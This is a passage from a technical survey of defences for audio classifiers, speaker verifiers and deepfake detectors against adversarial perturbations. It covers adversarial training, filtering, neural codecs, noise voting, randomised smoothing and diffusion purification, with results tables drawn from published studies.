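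A uniform training budget on a logarithmic spectrogram, such as 1 dB everywhere, can also be too large for loud sounds and far too small for quiet ones. Suppose a perturbation is 30 dB below a loud vowel in one frequency band. It can raise the level there by at most about 0.3 dB. In a pause 40 dB quieter than the vowel, the same perturbation is 10 dB louder than the background and raises the level by about 10 dB.

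Training on the waveform avoids this mismatch, but each inner step then has to send gradients back through feature extraction. With m = Wave2Mel(x), the chain rule gives

∇ₓL = Jᵀ · ∇ₘL

where J holds the slope of every spectrogram value with respect to every audio sample. Jati and colleagues built a log-mel front end from differentiable operations, so ordinary software computes this product automatically. Near-silence needs care, because the slope of log E is 1/E and becomes enormous as the energy E approaches zero. The usual fix is to compute log(E + c) with a small constant c. Without it, an L2 attack may put nearly all of its perturbation into silent passages, so the model rarely trains on perturbed speech.

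Recordings also differ in length, but the clips in a training batch must be equally long. Kawa, Plata and Syga (2022), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection*, trimmed long clips to about four seconds and repeated short ones to fill that time. If the deployed system repeats a short clip, it repeats the attacker's perturbation too. A training attack applied after the repetition could perturb each copy differently, which the real attacker cannot do.

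A fixed L2 budget is tighter for longer recordings, so training on ten-second clips would use weaker perturbations than training on one-second ones. A developer can instead fix the signal-to-noise ratio:

‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖x‖₂ · 10^(−SNR/20)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB, the perturbation's L2 norm can be up to 3.2% of the recording's. This limit grows with the recording's length and loudness, but the attacker can still concentrate the perturbation in a pause.

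The training loss depends on the type of output the model produces. A command classifier uses cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives the right class a low probability. Many transcribers use connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which adds up the probabilities of all the frame-by-frame outputs that collapse to the right transcript, so the inner attack lowers the probability of the whole sentence. Transcribers that write one token at a time, such as Whisper, usually train with the correct earlier tokens supplied at each step. This loss doesn't capture how one wrong word leads to the next, so an inner attack that uses it may understate the damage the same perturbation would do in use.

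Jati and colleagues point out that most speaker verifiers learn by classifying a fixed group of speakers, and that developers then use the embedding from inside the network to compare new voices. Robust classification of the training speakers doesn't guarantee stable embeddings for new speakers. A developer can train for stable embeddings directly by having the inner attack minimise the cosine similarity between the embeddings e(x + δ) and e(x), and then training the network to keep the two close. Like the second term in TRADES, this needs no labels.

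### Results on speakers, environmental sounds and deepfakes

The three studies with the clearest figures for audio date from 2020 to 2022. Jati and colleagues used 100 hours of audiobook speech and averaged their results over ten training runs. They gave the attackers in their tests full access to each trained model.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | FGSM | Carlini and Wagner, L∞ | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini and Wagner, L2 |
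|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 25% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| FGSM | 82% | 20% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Lipschitz regularisation | 96% | 44% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, ten steps | 92% | 73% | 58% | 43% | 9% |

PGD training lowered clean accuracy by two points and was the only method with any resistance to 100-step PGD. Accuracy was about 48% against ten attack steps, 45% against twenty and 43% against a hundred. It had nearly levelled off, so more steps would probably reduce it only slightly.

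In the experiments by Jati and colleagues, FGSM training lowered clean accuracy by 12 points and made the model slightly easier to fool with FGSM itself. Their formula has no random start, so adding one, as Wong and colleagues did, might have helped. Lipschitz regularisation penalises the model when a small change in the input causes a large change in the output. It improved clean accuracy, but it took 2,500 passes through the data instead of 30 and still failed completely against PGD.

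A robust accuracy of 43% is a large gain over 0%, but it offers weak protection against a persistent attacker. If the attacker can submit three recordings and the outcomes are independent, the system has about an 8% chance of labeling all three correctly. However, these attacks only had to make the system name any wrong speaker, which is easier than making it name a particular one.

Alfonso Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal (2020), in *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers*, perturbed spectrograms rather than waveforms. They trained six image networks with FGSM on two collections of environmental sounds, using four kinds of spectrogram. Clean accuracy fell in all 48 combinations, with reported drops between 6.9% and 29.1%. It is unclear whether these are percentage points or shares of the original accuracy, but the largest drop would rule out most uses in either case.

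With perturbations limited to an L2 norm of 3, six attacks had an average success score of 49% to 59% on the adversarially trained models. Without the limit, the average exceeded 90% for every model, as one would expect. A more useful measure is the size of the perturbation needed, which was 1.4 to 2.9 times as large as for a model without adversarial training, or about 3 to 9 dB larger. But the attacks changed the spectrogram and not the audio, so these ratios don't measure how much louder the attack would sound.

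Kawa and colleagues fine-tuned an existing deepfake detector, LCNN, which has about 467,000 parameters, because training from scratch with adversarial examples had trouble converging. They used three attacks, each at three strengths: FGSM, L2 PGD with ten steps, and FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary. At each training step, the method picks one attack or none, and it more often picks whichever has recently caused the highest loss. It changes how often it picks each option gradually, and reserves a minimum share of the picks for unaltered audio and for each attack. Without the reserved shares, the method did only slightly better than picking at random. Without the gradual changes as well, it did worse than random, partly because one or a few attacks soon dominated the training.

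Adversarial training cut the detector's average EER under white-box attack from 78.7% to 12.5%. It also raised the EER on unaltered audio from 2.3% to 8.8%, which Kawa and colleagues call "still satisfactory", but at the EER threshold the detector now wrongly rejects 88 of every 1,000 genuine recordings instead of 23.

Adversarial training is even less worthwhile when the attacker has only a substitute model. Kawa and colleagues report an average EER of 11.3% for transferred attacks after training, while their individual results before training average 12.8%. This small gain comes entirely from attacks made on SpecRNet, a small detector similar in size to LCNN. For attacks made on RawNet3, a much larger detector, the average EER rose from 5.7% to 9.6%. Those attacks had done little damage before training, and the trained detector makes more mistakes in general. An operator who can keep the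 model secret might do better without adversarial training.

The test attacks also appear to be the same ones the detector trained on. Their largest perturbation budgets, 0.001 for L∞ and 0.2 for L2, are a fifth of those Kayhan and Yan later used against deepfake detectors, so the 12.5% is probably too optimistic for an attacker who adds a little more noise.

### Large pretrained speech models

Comparable figures for recent speech recognisers and large pretrained speech models are scarce. The older studies used networks small enough to train from scratch on a single machine. Large models already take far more computation to train, before the sixfold increase from adversarial training, and the developer may not have the original training data. Fine-tuning is the realistic option, but ordinary fine-tuning does not replace adversarial training. *TransferBreaker* found that attacks made on the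 public model still work against the fine-tuned version.

If robustness built into a shared model carried over to every task that uses it, a developer would need to build it in only once. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) studies robustness in this arrangement, using three pretrained models, Wav2Vec2, HuBERT and WavLM, to recognise keywords, spoken requests, speakers and emotions. The pretrained network stays frozen, and each task has its own small trained part that combines the network's features and chooses a class. However, a single attack on the shared features could then threaten all four tasks.

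The tests in this study are also broader than the older ones. They limit perturbations to a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB and cover the full test sets. They use a strong form of PGD, an attack that reduces the correct class's lead over the other classes, and another that pushes the combined features as far as possible from their original values. A fourth attack uses masking to hide its perturbation, which none of the three older studies included.

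Robustness to ordinary noise is a poor guide to robustness against adversarial attacks. In *Speech Robust Bench* (2024), Whisper and two Nvidia models, Canary and Parakeet, coped best with everyday disturbances but resisted adversarial perturbations less well than the older Wav2Vec models. Earlier, when Jati and colleagues added white noise to the training data, clean accuracy rose by one percentage point, but accuracy under FGSM fell from 25% to 17% and PGD still fooled the model every time. Random noise almost never points in the direction that does the most damage, so training on it does little to protect the model against attacks that do.

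### Attacks outside the training budget

In the speaker recognition test, accuracy was 43% under L∞ PGD but only 9% under Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. Jati and colleagues suspect that the L∞ training explains the gap, and the geometry supports this explanation. Training at an L∞ budget of 0.002 also covers every perturbation with an L2 norm up to 0.002, because such a perturbation cannot change any sample by more than 0.002. But the matching L2 budget for one second of audio is 0.253, about 126 times larger, and most perturbations of that size lie outside the set the model trained on.

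But the gap between 43% and 9% probably exaggerates the effect. The L2 attack has no fixed limit, so it should eventually fool almost any model. A fair comparison would give both attacks matching budgets, or report how much larger the L2 perturbation had to be after training.

A defender can train on several norms and budgets at once, as Kawa and colleagues did, but this takes more computing or sacrifices more clean accuracy. Some resistance carries over to attacks not used in training. *DeePen* (2025) retrained a deepfake detector on one or more of 17 audio manipulations and found that training on a single one could also help against others that seemed unrelated. Lan and colleagues would rate such a defence as medium in generality, above one that stops only the attack it was trained on.

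Attacks that don't add a bounded signal to the waveform are a more serious problem. The feature-based attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* can change most samples by far more than ε, yet the result still sounds like speech. The study reports an advantage of 36.2 percentage points in word error rate against several training-based defences. Increasing the L∞ budget would be a crude solution, because the set S would then include vast numbers of noisy recordings that no attacker needs, and the model would lose accuracy on clean audio in learning to resist them. Training on the feature-based attack makes more sense, but it requires running the speech generator inside the inner loop.

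The defender also has to repeat adversarial training whenever the model changes. This is most burdensome in deepfake detection, where new speech generators appear constantly and detectors need frequent updates. A separate purifier or adversarial-example detector may need fewer changes when the classifier changes.

An adversarially trained model needs no more computation in use than an ordinary model of the same size. WaveGuard, by contrast, has to transcribe every recording twice, and FraudWhistler scores eight extra copies of each. This difference can be decisive for a battery-powered device that listens all day for a command word.

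Adversarial training also adds no separate component for an attacker to get around. The defence is in the model's weights, so ordinary white-box PGD attacks all of it, without BPDA or averaging over random draws. This makes published results easier to check, provided that the attack runs for enough steps and the training hasn't merely made the model's gradients misleading. Starting PGD from several random points and adding a query attack helps to rule out misleading gradients.

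## Purification with filters, codecs and random noise

Purification alters the recording x and leaves the model unchanged, unlike adversarial training, which changes only the model. The altered copy, g(x), is the model's only input, and the model's output for it is the final prediction.

Purification requires more of an alteration than detection does, because the alteration must correct the classifier's answer, not just change it. If an alteration made a digit classifier choose one of the ten digits at random for every adversarial example, a detector that flags changed answers would catch 90% of the attacks. A purifier using the same alteration would give the right digit only 10% of the time, and the user would get no warning when it was wrong.

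### Smoothing, rounding and filtering

A mean filter replaces each sample with the average of itself and its neighbours. With three samples at 16 kHz, it multiplies the amplitude at frequency f by

| 1 + 2·cos(2πf / 16,000) | / 3

At a 16 kHz sampling rate, averaging each sample with its two neighbours keeps 95% of the amplitude at 1 kHz, a third at 4 kHz and nothing at 5.3 kHz. This removes most of the perturbation's high frequencies, but also those of the speech, where an "s" has most of its energy. A Gaussian filter works similarly but gives nearer samples more weight. A median filter replaces each sample with the middle value of its group instead of the average. It removes isolated spikes completely but also flattens narrow peaks in the voice.

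Quantisation rounds each sample to the nearest multiple of a step q, which erases the perturbation unless it pushes the sample across a rounding boundary. Rounding adds its own error, typically about q/√12. A step of 256 units on the 16-bit scale gives an error of about 74 units, so rounding also acts as a crude noise source. At that step, any sample within 128 units of zero rounds to zero, which can remove soft consonants and the ends of words.

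Downsampling, low-pass filters and band-pass filters remove frequencies outside a chosen range and leave the rest nearly unchanged. An attacker who knows the range can put the whole perturbation inside it. The defender cannot narrow the range much, because the classifier needs the frequencies in it. Wu and colleagues attacked a digit classifier through five smoothing, downsampling and band-limiting filters, and after ten PGD steps its accuracy was no higher than 6% with any of them.

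### Adding noise and averaging the scores

Adding random noise n to an adversarial recording leaves the perturbation δ intact, so the model receives x + δ + n, where x is the clean recording. The noise helps against an attacker who ignored it, because that attacker tuned δ to one exact recording, and δ often has much less effect on a recording that differs slightly in every sample.

In *Voting for the right answer*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used this idea for speaker verification. Their defence makes 50 noisy copies of the test recording, scores them and the original, and compares the average score with the usual threshold. They attacked the verifier with five L∞ PGD steps that did not take the defence into account. The table shows error rates at a fixed threshold for a perturbation budget of 5, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The budget and σ both appear to be in 16-bit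 units.

| Defence | False acceptances, clean | False rejections, clean | False acceptances, attacked | False rejections, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | 2.6% | 71.8% | 74.9% |
| Gaussian filter | 1.9% | 3.0% | 56.9% | 62.2% |
| Mean filter | 2.7% | 2.1% | 59.7% | 65.5% |
| Median filter | 1.0% | 19.6% | 6.3% | 40.8% |
| 50 noisy copies, σ = 30 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 10.6% | 16.8% |
| 50 noisy copies, σ = 60 | 2.1% | 5.0% | 4.6% | 10.7% |
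| 50 noisy copies, σ = 120 | 1.6% | 8.1% | 2.5% | 12.2% |

The median filter allows few false acceptances, but it makes the system reject one genuine customer in five even without an attack, probably because it lowers everyone's similarity score. Resetting the threshold would let the system accept some of those customers, but also some attackers. Adding noise at σ = 60 produces fewer errors of both kinds under attack and reduces accuracy on clean speech far less. About ten noisy copies gave most of the benefit.

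Wu, Zhang and colleagues also tested the defence against an attacker who knows about the noise and optimises against several noisy copies at once. To save computation, they cut the defence to five copies. False acceptances rose only from 10.7% to 13.3%, and false rejections from 24.7% to 27.8%. Adding attack steps helped the attacker up to about ten steps and then made little difference.

There are reasons to doubt this result. The same kind of attack reached only 60.1% false acceptances against the Gaussian filter, compared with 71.8% against no filter. A Gaussian filter has an exact gradient and does little to stop an attacker who uses that gradient, so five steps were probably too few. The budget of 5 was also a sixth of the one Bai and colleagues used. In their tests, the noise was about 11 times the budget, close to the ratio of 12 here, yet a 50-step attack through the noise raised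 the verifier's EER to 41.6%.

### Compression and neural codecs

MP3 compression uses a model of hearing to decide which parts of a sound to store coarsely or drop. These include sounds masked by louder ones, so compression should damage perturbations hidden there. The evidence for this is thin. *MP3 Compression to Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020) tested the idea only against FGSM, according to Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*. The 2020 paper also recommended retraining the recogniser on compressed speech, so adding compression to an existing recogniser may not be enough.

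A neural codec learns from data how to compress audio. An encoder turns each short stretch of audio into a vector, and the codec replaces that vector with the nearest entries in learned lists called codebooks. A decoder then rebuilds the waveform from those entries. If the perturbation is too small to change any of the entries, the output is the same as for the clean recording. If it changes some of them, the output still sounds like speech but may sound like a slightly different speaker. Compression also discards fine detail in the voice that a speaker verifier may need.

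Bai and colleagues compared three codecs with plain noise on the ECAPA-TDNN verifier. Each EER under attack in the table averages the results of attacks with 10, 50 and 200 steps. MI-FGSM is an L∞ attack that carries momentum from one step to the next. The noise levels are on the −1 to 1 scale.

| Purifier | Clean EER | EER, MI-FGSM | EER, L2 PGD | EER, L∞ PGD | FAKEBOB success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
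| None | 1.25% | 59.08% | 63.67% | 59.70% | 76.60% |
| DAC | 1.70% | 13.72% | 13.52% | 11.12% | 3.33% |
| SpeechTokenizer | 2.50% | 7.77% | 7.63% | 6.68% | 5.67% |
| AcademiCodec | 5.35% | 7.82% | 7.95% | 7.73% | 2.40% |
| Noise, σ = 0.005 | 2.20% | 3.95% | 3.48% | 3.40% | 4.07% |
| Noise, σ = 0.01 | 2.95% | 3.63% | 3.40% | 3.43% | 3.13% |
| Noise, σ = 0.02 | 4.35% | 5.13% | 5.00% | 4.95% | 2.53% |

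DAC degrades clean speech the least but also removes the least of the attack, as expected of a codec that reproduces its input faithfully. AcademiCodec lowers the EER under attack to about 8%, but more than quadruples the clean EER. SpeechTokenizer is a better trade-off, since it does as well as AcademiCodec or better against all three gradient attacks with less than half the clean EER. AcademiCodec does better only against FAKEBOB, the query attack.

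Plain noise defends against the gradient attacks better than all three codecs. At σ = 0.005, its clean EER is lower than SpeechTokenizer's, and its EER under attack is about half of SpeechTokenizer's. Noise is also faster, with a real-time factor of 0.006 for the whole system, compared with 0.017 or 0.018 with a codec.

The codecs preserve sound quality better than random noise does. On clean audiobook speech, an automatic predictor of listeners' ratings gave 4.18 for the originals, 3.89 after SpeechTokenizer and 2.00 after noise at σ = 0.01. The transcripts were about equally accurate after either treatment. Sound quality matters only if people hear the purified copy, and a bank, for example, can send the noisy copy to the verifier and store the original for its staff.

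The gradient attacks in the table target only the verifier, not the purifier. With DAC as the purifier, 200 steps of MI-FGSM are less effective than 50, giving an EER of 14.45% instead of 18.85%. The extra steps fit the perturbation more closely to the verifier without the codec, which doesn't help the perturbation survive the codec.

Bai and colleagues did not include the codecs in their adaptive test, so how well codecs resist an informed attacker remains unknown. There is little reason to expect strong resistance, because an attacker can reuse a method that developers already use to train codecs. Choosing the nearest codebook entry gives no useful gradient, so developers usually copy the gradient past that step unchanged, which is BPDA with the identity function.

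### Speaker identification under adaptive attacks

Joshi and colleagues tested defences for a system that picks the speaker of a recording from a group of 40, using 1,283 recordings. They included the defence in every attack they made on it. One defence adds noise with σ = 0.2 on the −1 to 1 scale, after retraining the network on noisy speech. A second passes the spectrogram through a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. A third uses a vocoder, a neural network that generates a waveform from a mel spectrogram. It is a learned counterpart of the mel inversion in WaveGuard.

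For the autoencoder and the vocoder, the attackers either computed exact gradients or used BPDA. The table gives the share of recordings identified correctly.

| Defence and gradients | Clean | L∞ PGD, 0.001 | L∞ PGD, 0.01 | Carlini and Wagner, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.3% | 0% | 1.4% |
| Noise | 98.0% | 97.8% | 97.7% | 96.9% |
| Autoencoder, BPDA | 98.9% | 67.2% | 12.7% | 56.1% |
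| Autoencoder, exact | 99.4% | 35.3% | 1.3% | 50.2% |
| Vocoder, BPDA | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 98.8% |
| Vocoder, exact | 97.0% | 36.4% | 0.8% | 37.5% |
| Noise then vocoder, exact | 95.8% | 93.3% | 86.7% | 92.8% |

At a perturbation budget of 0.01, accuracy with the vocoder is 99.5% against BPDA but 0.8% against an attack that uses exact gradients. BPDA is weaker because it substitutes the identity function for the vocoder when computing gradients. This is a poor approximation because a vocoder generates new sample values, even when the output sounds the same. The vocoder is differentiable, so anyone who has its parameters can run the stronger attack.

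Noise did much better, and putting a vocoder after it didn't help against exact gradients. Joshi and colleagues found that the noise has to be loud, with σ about ten times the L∞ budget, which is close to the ratio that worked in the voting study. Without retraining, accuracy with noise at σ = 0.01 was 99.4% at a budget of 0.001 but 0% at 0.01. Retraining mattered too, since at σ = 0.2 the network that had not trained on such noise identified only 87.3% of clean recordings.

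The accuracy figures for noise are probably too high. Joshi and colleagues do not mention averaging over noise draws, which EOT requires, and their main tests seem to use only seven PGD steps. When they ran 50 or 100 steps against noise followed by the vocoder, accuracy fell to between 70% and 78%, even though these attacks used BPDA. Comparable short attacks had left it at about 95%.

The defence also failed to transfer to speaker verification. The vocoder alone raised the clean EER from 2.2% to 3.1%. Adding noise at σ = 0.1 before the vocoder raised it to 21.3%, while lowering the EER under L∞ PGD at 0.001 from 50% to 27.9%. Deciding whether two short recordings come from the same unknown speaker tolerates much less noise than telling 40 known voices apart.

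### Randomised smoothing

Noise can do something that no filter or codec above can do. If a system classifies many noisy copies of a recording and returns the most common answer, mathematics can prove that no small perturbation changes that answer. This is randomised smoothing. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, give the guarantee, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019:

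R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the share of noisy copies that get the most common answer, which must be above one half. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre, that has a share p of the curve to its left. The answer stays the same for every perturbation with an L2 norm below R. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, and

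R = 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64

The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the recording, and a perturbation moves the whole cloud in one direction by ‖δ‖₂. In the worst case, this move is straight towards a flat boundary that separates the copies that get the original answer from those that don't. Since 90% of the cloud lies on the near side, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the centre. After a move of 0.25, 78% of the copies still get the original answer, which loses its majority only when the centre reaches the boundary. With any other arrangement of the wrong answers, it takes at least as large a move to change the majority.

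For one second of audio at 16 kHz, an L2 radius of 0.64 covers every perturbation that changes each sample by at most 0.64/√16,000, or about 0.005.

The defender can't measure p exactly, so they use a cautious lower estimate from a finite number of copies. If 10,000 copies all get the same answer, p is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives R ≈ 3.2σ. With 100,000 copies, R can reach at most about 3.8σ. In practice, certifying much larger perturbations requires louder noise.

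The guarantee also holds for a recording that has already been attacked. If the system computes a radius of 0.64 around the recording it received, and the attacker could change the original by at most 0.25, the system would have given the same answer for the original. The proof doesn't show that this answer is correct.

### What the proofs cover on real audio

Wu and colleagues certified their spoken-digit classifier using 100,000 noisy copies of each recording. For σ = 0.5, the table gives the percentage of recordings that are both classified correctly and certified up to each L2 radius.

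| System | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 30 | 21 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Classifier trained on noisy audio | 49 | 39 | 33 | 14 | 3 |
| AudioPure's denoiser before the classifier | 45 | 40 | 35 | 21 | 13 |

AudioPure uses a diffusion model to remove some of the added noise before classification. At σ = 0.5, the system classifies 45% of recordings correctly at radius 0 and 40% certifiably correctly at radius 0.25, which is close to the L2 budget of 0.253 used in the attack tests. At σ = 1.0, these figures fall to 27% and 22%. The formula in the appendix multiplies the random signal by √σ rather than σ. If the experiments did the same, the noise level reported as 0.5 was actually 0.71, and the true radii are somewhat larger than reported.

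These accuracies are low because the noise is very loud. On the 16-bit scale, σ = 0.5 is 16,384 units, which is louder than almost any speech. Without noise, the same classifier gets every digit right.

Park and colleagues used much quieter noise, between 0.0025 and 0.02, and their classifiers stayed accurate. About 92% of recordings from 12 Speech Commands classes were classified correctly with a radius above zero, as were between 66% and 69% of those from ESC-50, a set of environmental sounds. But the perturbations covered are tiny. At the loudest noise, the median radius for Speech Commands was 0.064, 66 dB below the speech. If the speech in the digit test had a typical sample amplitude of 0.1, a radius of 0.25 would be only 34 dB below it, close to the level of real attacks.

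The median certified radius in both datasets was 3.2σ at every noise level, the largest that 10,000 noisy copies can certify. More than half of the recordings therefore reached this limit, which means the classifiers gave nearly all of their copies the same label. The classifiers could probably have tolerated much louder noise, and the tests don't show where accuracy would start to fall.

Park and colleagues were mainly concerned that a certified radius means little unless one knows where the system adds the noise. On ESC-50, adding noise to the log-mel spectrogram certified 68.4% of recordings, compared with 65.5% for adding it to the waveform. The higher figure covers changes to the spectrogram, though, so it gives no direct guarantee against an attacker who submits audio. In a silent passage, a faint waveform perturbation can change the spectrogram greatly.

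Clipping the noisy waveform to the range from −1 to 1 lowered certified accuracy on Speech Commands from 92.3% to 80.1%. The reported signal-to-noise ratios imply that the recordings had been scaled to a typical sample magnitude of 1, so clipping must have distorted the speech heavily. The certificate remains valid, but it applies to the classifier with clipping included.

### Why a proof gives a lower figure than an attack

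For one fixed system, the true robust accuracy lies between the share of recordings proven to resist every attack and the share that survived one attack in a test. A better attack can only lower the test figure.

The formula widens the gap because it uses only p to describe the classifier. It therefore covers the worst case, in which all the wrong answers lie in the direction the attacker chose. This case is rare in real classifiers, so some recordings without a certificate would withstand every attack.

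The noise level is often a bigger cause of the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy. In attack tests with an L2 budget of 0.253, AudioPure kept 84% accuracy, compared with a certified 40% at nearly the same distance. But the two figures come from different settings of the defence. The attacked version added far less noise than the certified one, with a standard deviation of about 0.024 if it follows the noise schedule that Wu and colleagues give for their spectrogram model. At that level, the certified radius is only 0.09 even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label. Certifying a radius of 0.253 takes noise with a standard deviation of at least 0.066, and much more if the copies disagree.

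The same arithmetic explains how noise can stop ordinary attacks but fail against an informed one. In the voting study, the noise of 60 units is much larger than the perturbation of 5 units in any single sample. But the noise varies randomly from sample to sample, while an attacker can choose the change to every sample so that they all push the classifier towards the same result. Over one second, 5 units per sample add up to an L2 norm of about 632, more than ten times σ. If the 50 noisy copies were all accepted or all rejected, the certified radius would be about 68. The defence would be provably safe up to that distance, but its safety between 68 and 632 would depend on the attacker's skill.

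A certificate also covers only perturbations that are small in the L2 norm. Delaying a recording by one sample is inaudible, yet it can change the waveform by more than any certified radius in the digit test. That delay is harmless, but an attacker can use added echo or altered speech features, which can also exceed the radius.

### Transcripts and speakers

A transcriber rarely produces the same complete sentence for most of the noisy copies. If each word is right in 95% of the copies, independently of the others, a ten-word sentence is entirely right in 60% of them and a 20-word sentence in only 36%. There may then be no complete transcript that most copies share, in which case the formula certifies nothing.

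Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, adapted smoothing to speech recognition with ROVER, which lines up several transcripts and takes a vote on each word. This can recover a sentence even when no single transcript is fully correct. Its robustness is harder to certify, because an extra or missing word in one transcript can change how the others line up.

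Computing time is also a problem. Hussain and colleagues measured 2.54 seconds per recording for DeepSpeech. At that rate, 16 copies take about 41 seconds on one processor, and 10,000 copies take seven hours. Faster hardware makes a vote over a few copies feasible, but not a certificate for every command.

Speaker recognition fits the formula better. *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations* (2025) extends certification to this task. An earlier study, *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019), argued that smoothing doesn't suit systems that pick the enrolled speaker with the nearest embedding, because they return a label without a probability. It instead applied smoothing to a gender classifier, the first stage of its identification process. But the formula doesn't need a probability from the model, because the defender can estimate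 p by counting how often the noisy copies get each label.

For verification, the defender can count acceptances and rejections in the same way, with the enrolment recording and the threshold held fixed. If the verifier rejects 99% of the noisy copies of an impostor's recording, no perturbation below 2.3σ can get the recording accepted by majority vote. The obstacle is that noise makes the verifier less accurate. With noise at σ = 0.1, the verifier that Joshi and colleagues tested had a clean EER of 21.3%, and even unanimous votes from 10,000 copies would certify a radius of only 0.32.

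## Purification with diffusion models

Adding random noise to a recording can mask an adversarial perturbation, but it also damages the speech. A diffusion model seems to solve this problem because it learns to remove Gaussian noise from recordings. The defender adds noise to each incoming recording and uses the model to remove it, hoping to remove the perturbation as well. Wu and colleagues apply this method to a spoken-digit classifier in AudioPure and report 84% accuracy against an attacker who knows the defence.

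### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model defines a series of noise levels. Step n mixes the recording from the previous step with a little fresh noise of variance βₙ:

xₙ = √(1 − βₙ) · xₙ₋₁ + √βₙ · z

where z is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Sums of Gaussian noise are also Gaussian, so one formula covers all n steps at once:

xₙ = √ᾱₙ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₙ) · z, with ᾱₙ = (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) … (1 − βₙ)

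AudioPure uses DiffWave, a pretrained diffusion model for waveforms. Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024) use the same model in *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition via Diffusion Models* and give its noise schedule as 200 steps, with βₙ rising evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. Generating speech from noise takes all 200 steps, but purification uses only the first few. AudioPure's default is three, which adds noise with a standard deviation of √0.0006, or about 0.024 for waveforms scaled from −1 to 1.

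To remove the noise, the defender needs a neural network ε_θ(xₙ, n) that estimates the noise in xₙ. Its training mixes clean recordings with known noise and minimises the average of

‖ z − ε_θ( √ᾱₙ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₙ) · z, n ) ‖²

The purifier then works back from the chosen level to zero. Each step subtracts part of the estimated noise and adds some fresh noise:

xₙ₋₁ = ( xₙ − βₙ / √(1 − ᾱₙ) · ε_θ(xₙ, n) ) / √(1 − βₙ) + √β̃ₙ · z

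Here β̃ₙ = βₙ · (1 − ᾱₙ₋₁) / (1 − ᾱₙ), except in the last step, where β̃₁ = β₁. Image models work about equally well if βₙ replaces β̃ₙ, but Wu and colleagues found that this left DiffWave's output noisy.

The diffusion model doesn't need adversarial examples to train. It learns to reconstruct speech corrupted by Gaussian noise, so when such noise masks an adversarial perturbation, the model should remove both.

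Two proofs support this idea. Wu and colleagues show that the distributions of clean and adversarial recordings become more alike with every noising step. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *WavePurifier* that after the same noise is added to a clean recording and its adversarial version, the two differ by √ᾱₙ · δ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

Neither proof says much about three steps. At that level √ᾱ₃ is 0.9997, so the perturbation keeps 99.97% of its size. The distributions also remain far apart. For one second of audio in which the attacker has changed every sample by 0.002, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the noisy clean version and the noisy adversarial one is

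ᾱ₃ · ‖δ‖₂² / ( 2(1 − ᾱ₃) ) ≈ 0.064 / 0.0012 ≈ 53

A divergence of zero would mean that the two distributions are identical. At a divergence of 53, a program given δ could tell them apart almost without error. Three steps of noise therefore do not erase the perturbation, and whether it still affects the output depends on the denoiser and the classifier.

### How much noise to add

Wu and colleagues tested AudioPure with different numbers of diffusion steps and perturbation budgets. The table gives percentage accuracy on spoken digits under a ten-step PGD attack that took the purifier into account. DiffWave's schedule determines the noise levels.

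| Steps | Standard deviation of the noise | Budget 0.002 | Budget 0.004 | Budget 0.008 | Budget 0.016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 94 | 76 | 27 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.017 | 90 | 89 | 70 | 21 |
| 3 | 0.024 | 89 | 86 | 85 | 53 |
| 5 | 0.039 | 84 | 83 | 84 | 69 |
| 7 | 0.053 | 77 | 74 | 74 | 57 |
| 10 | 0.074 | 67 | 66 | 68 | 63 |

For up to five steps, accuracy depends mostly on the ratio of the noise to the budget. Accuracy is 83% to 94% when the noise is at least three times the budget, 69% to 76% when it is a little over twice the budget, and only 21% to 27% when it barely exceeds the budget. After ten steps, the budget hardly matters. Most errors there probably occur because the purifier has removed so much of the speech that it sometimes rebuilds the wrong digit.

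The defender has to choose the number of steps without knowing the attacker's budget. One step works best at a budget of 0.002 but is useless at 0.016, where five steps keep accuracy at 69%. At the smaller budget, five steps give accuracy ten points lower than one step does. A budget of 0.016 is about 524 units on the 16-bit scale, which many listeners would notice, so a defender concerned mainly with inaudible attacks can use fewer steps. With five steps, accuracy falls to 42% at a budget of 0.03 and to zero at 0.05.

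These figures come from a short attack. With the default three purification steps and a perturbation budget of 0.002, accuracy falls from 89% after ten PGD steps to 84% after seventy, then stays there. Clean accuracy is 97%, compared with 100% for the undefended classifier.

The result depends on the classifier and the data. Under the longer attack, four networks that take spectrograms as input kept an accuracy of 79% to 85%, while one that takes the raw waveform kept 70%. On a dataset of four spoken keywords, AudioPure's clean accuracy was 91% and its robust accuracy 61%, even though the attack took only ten steps. The test set had 100 recordings, so the robust accuracy could be off by about ten points. The diffusion model's further training on these keywords also used just 3,770 recordings.

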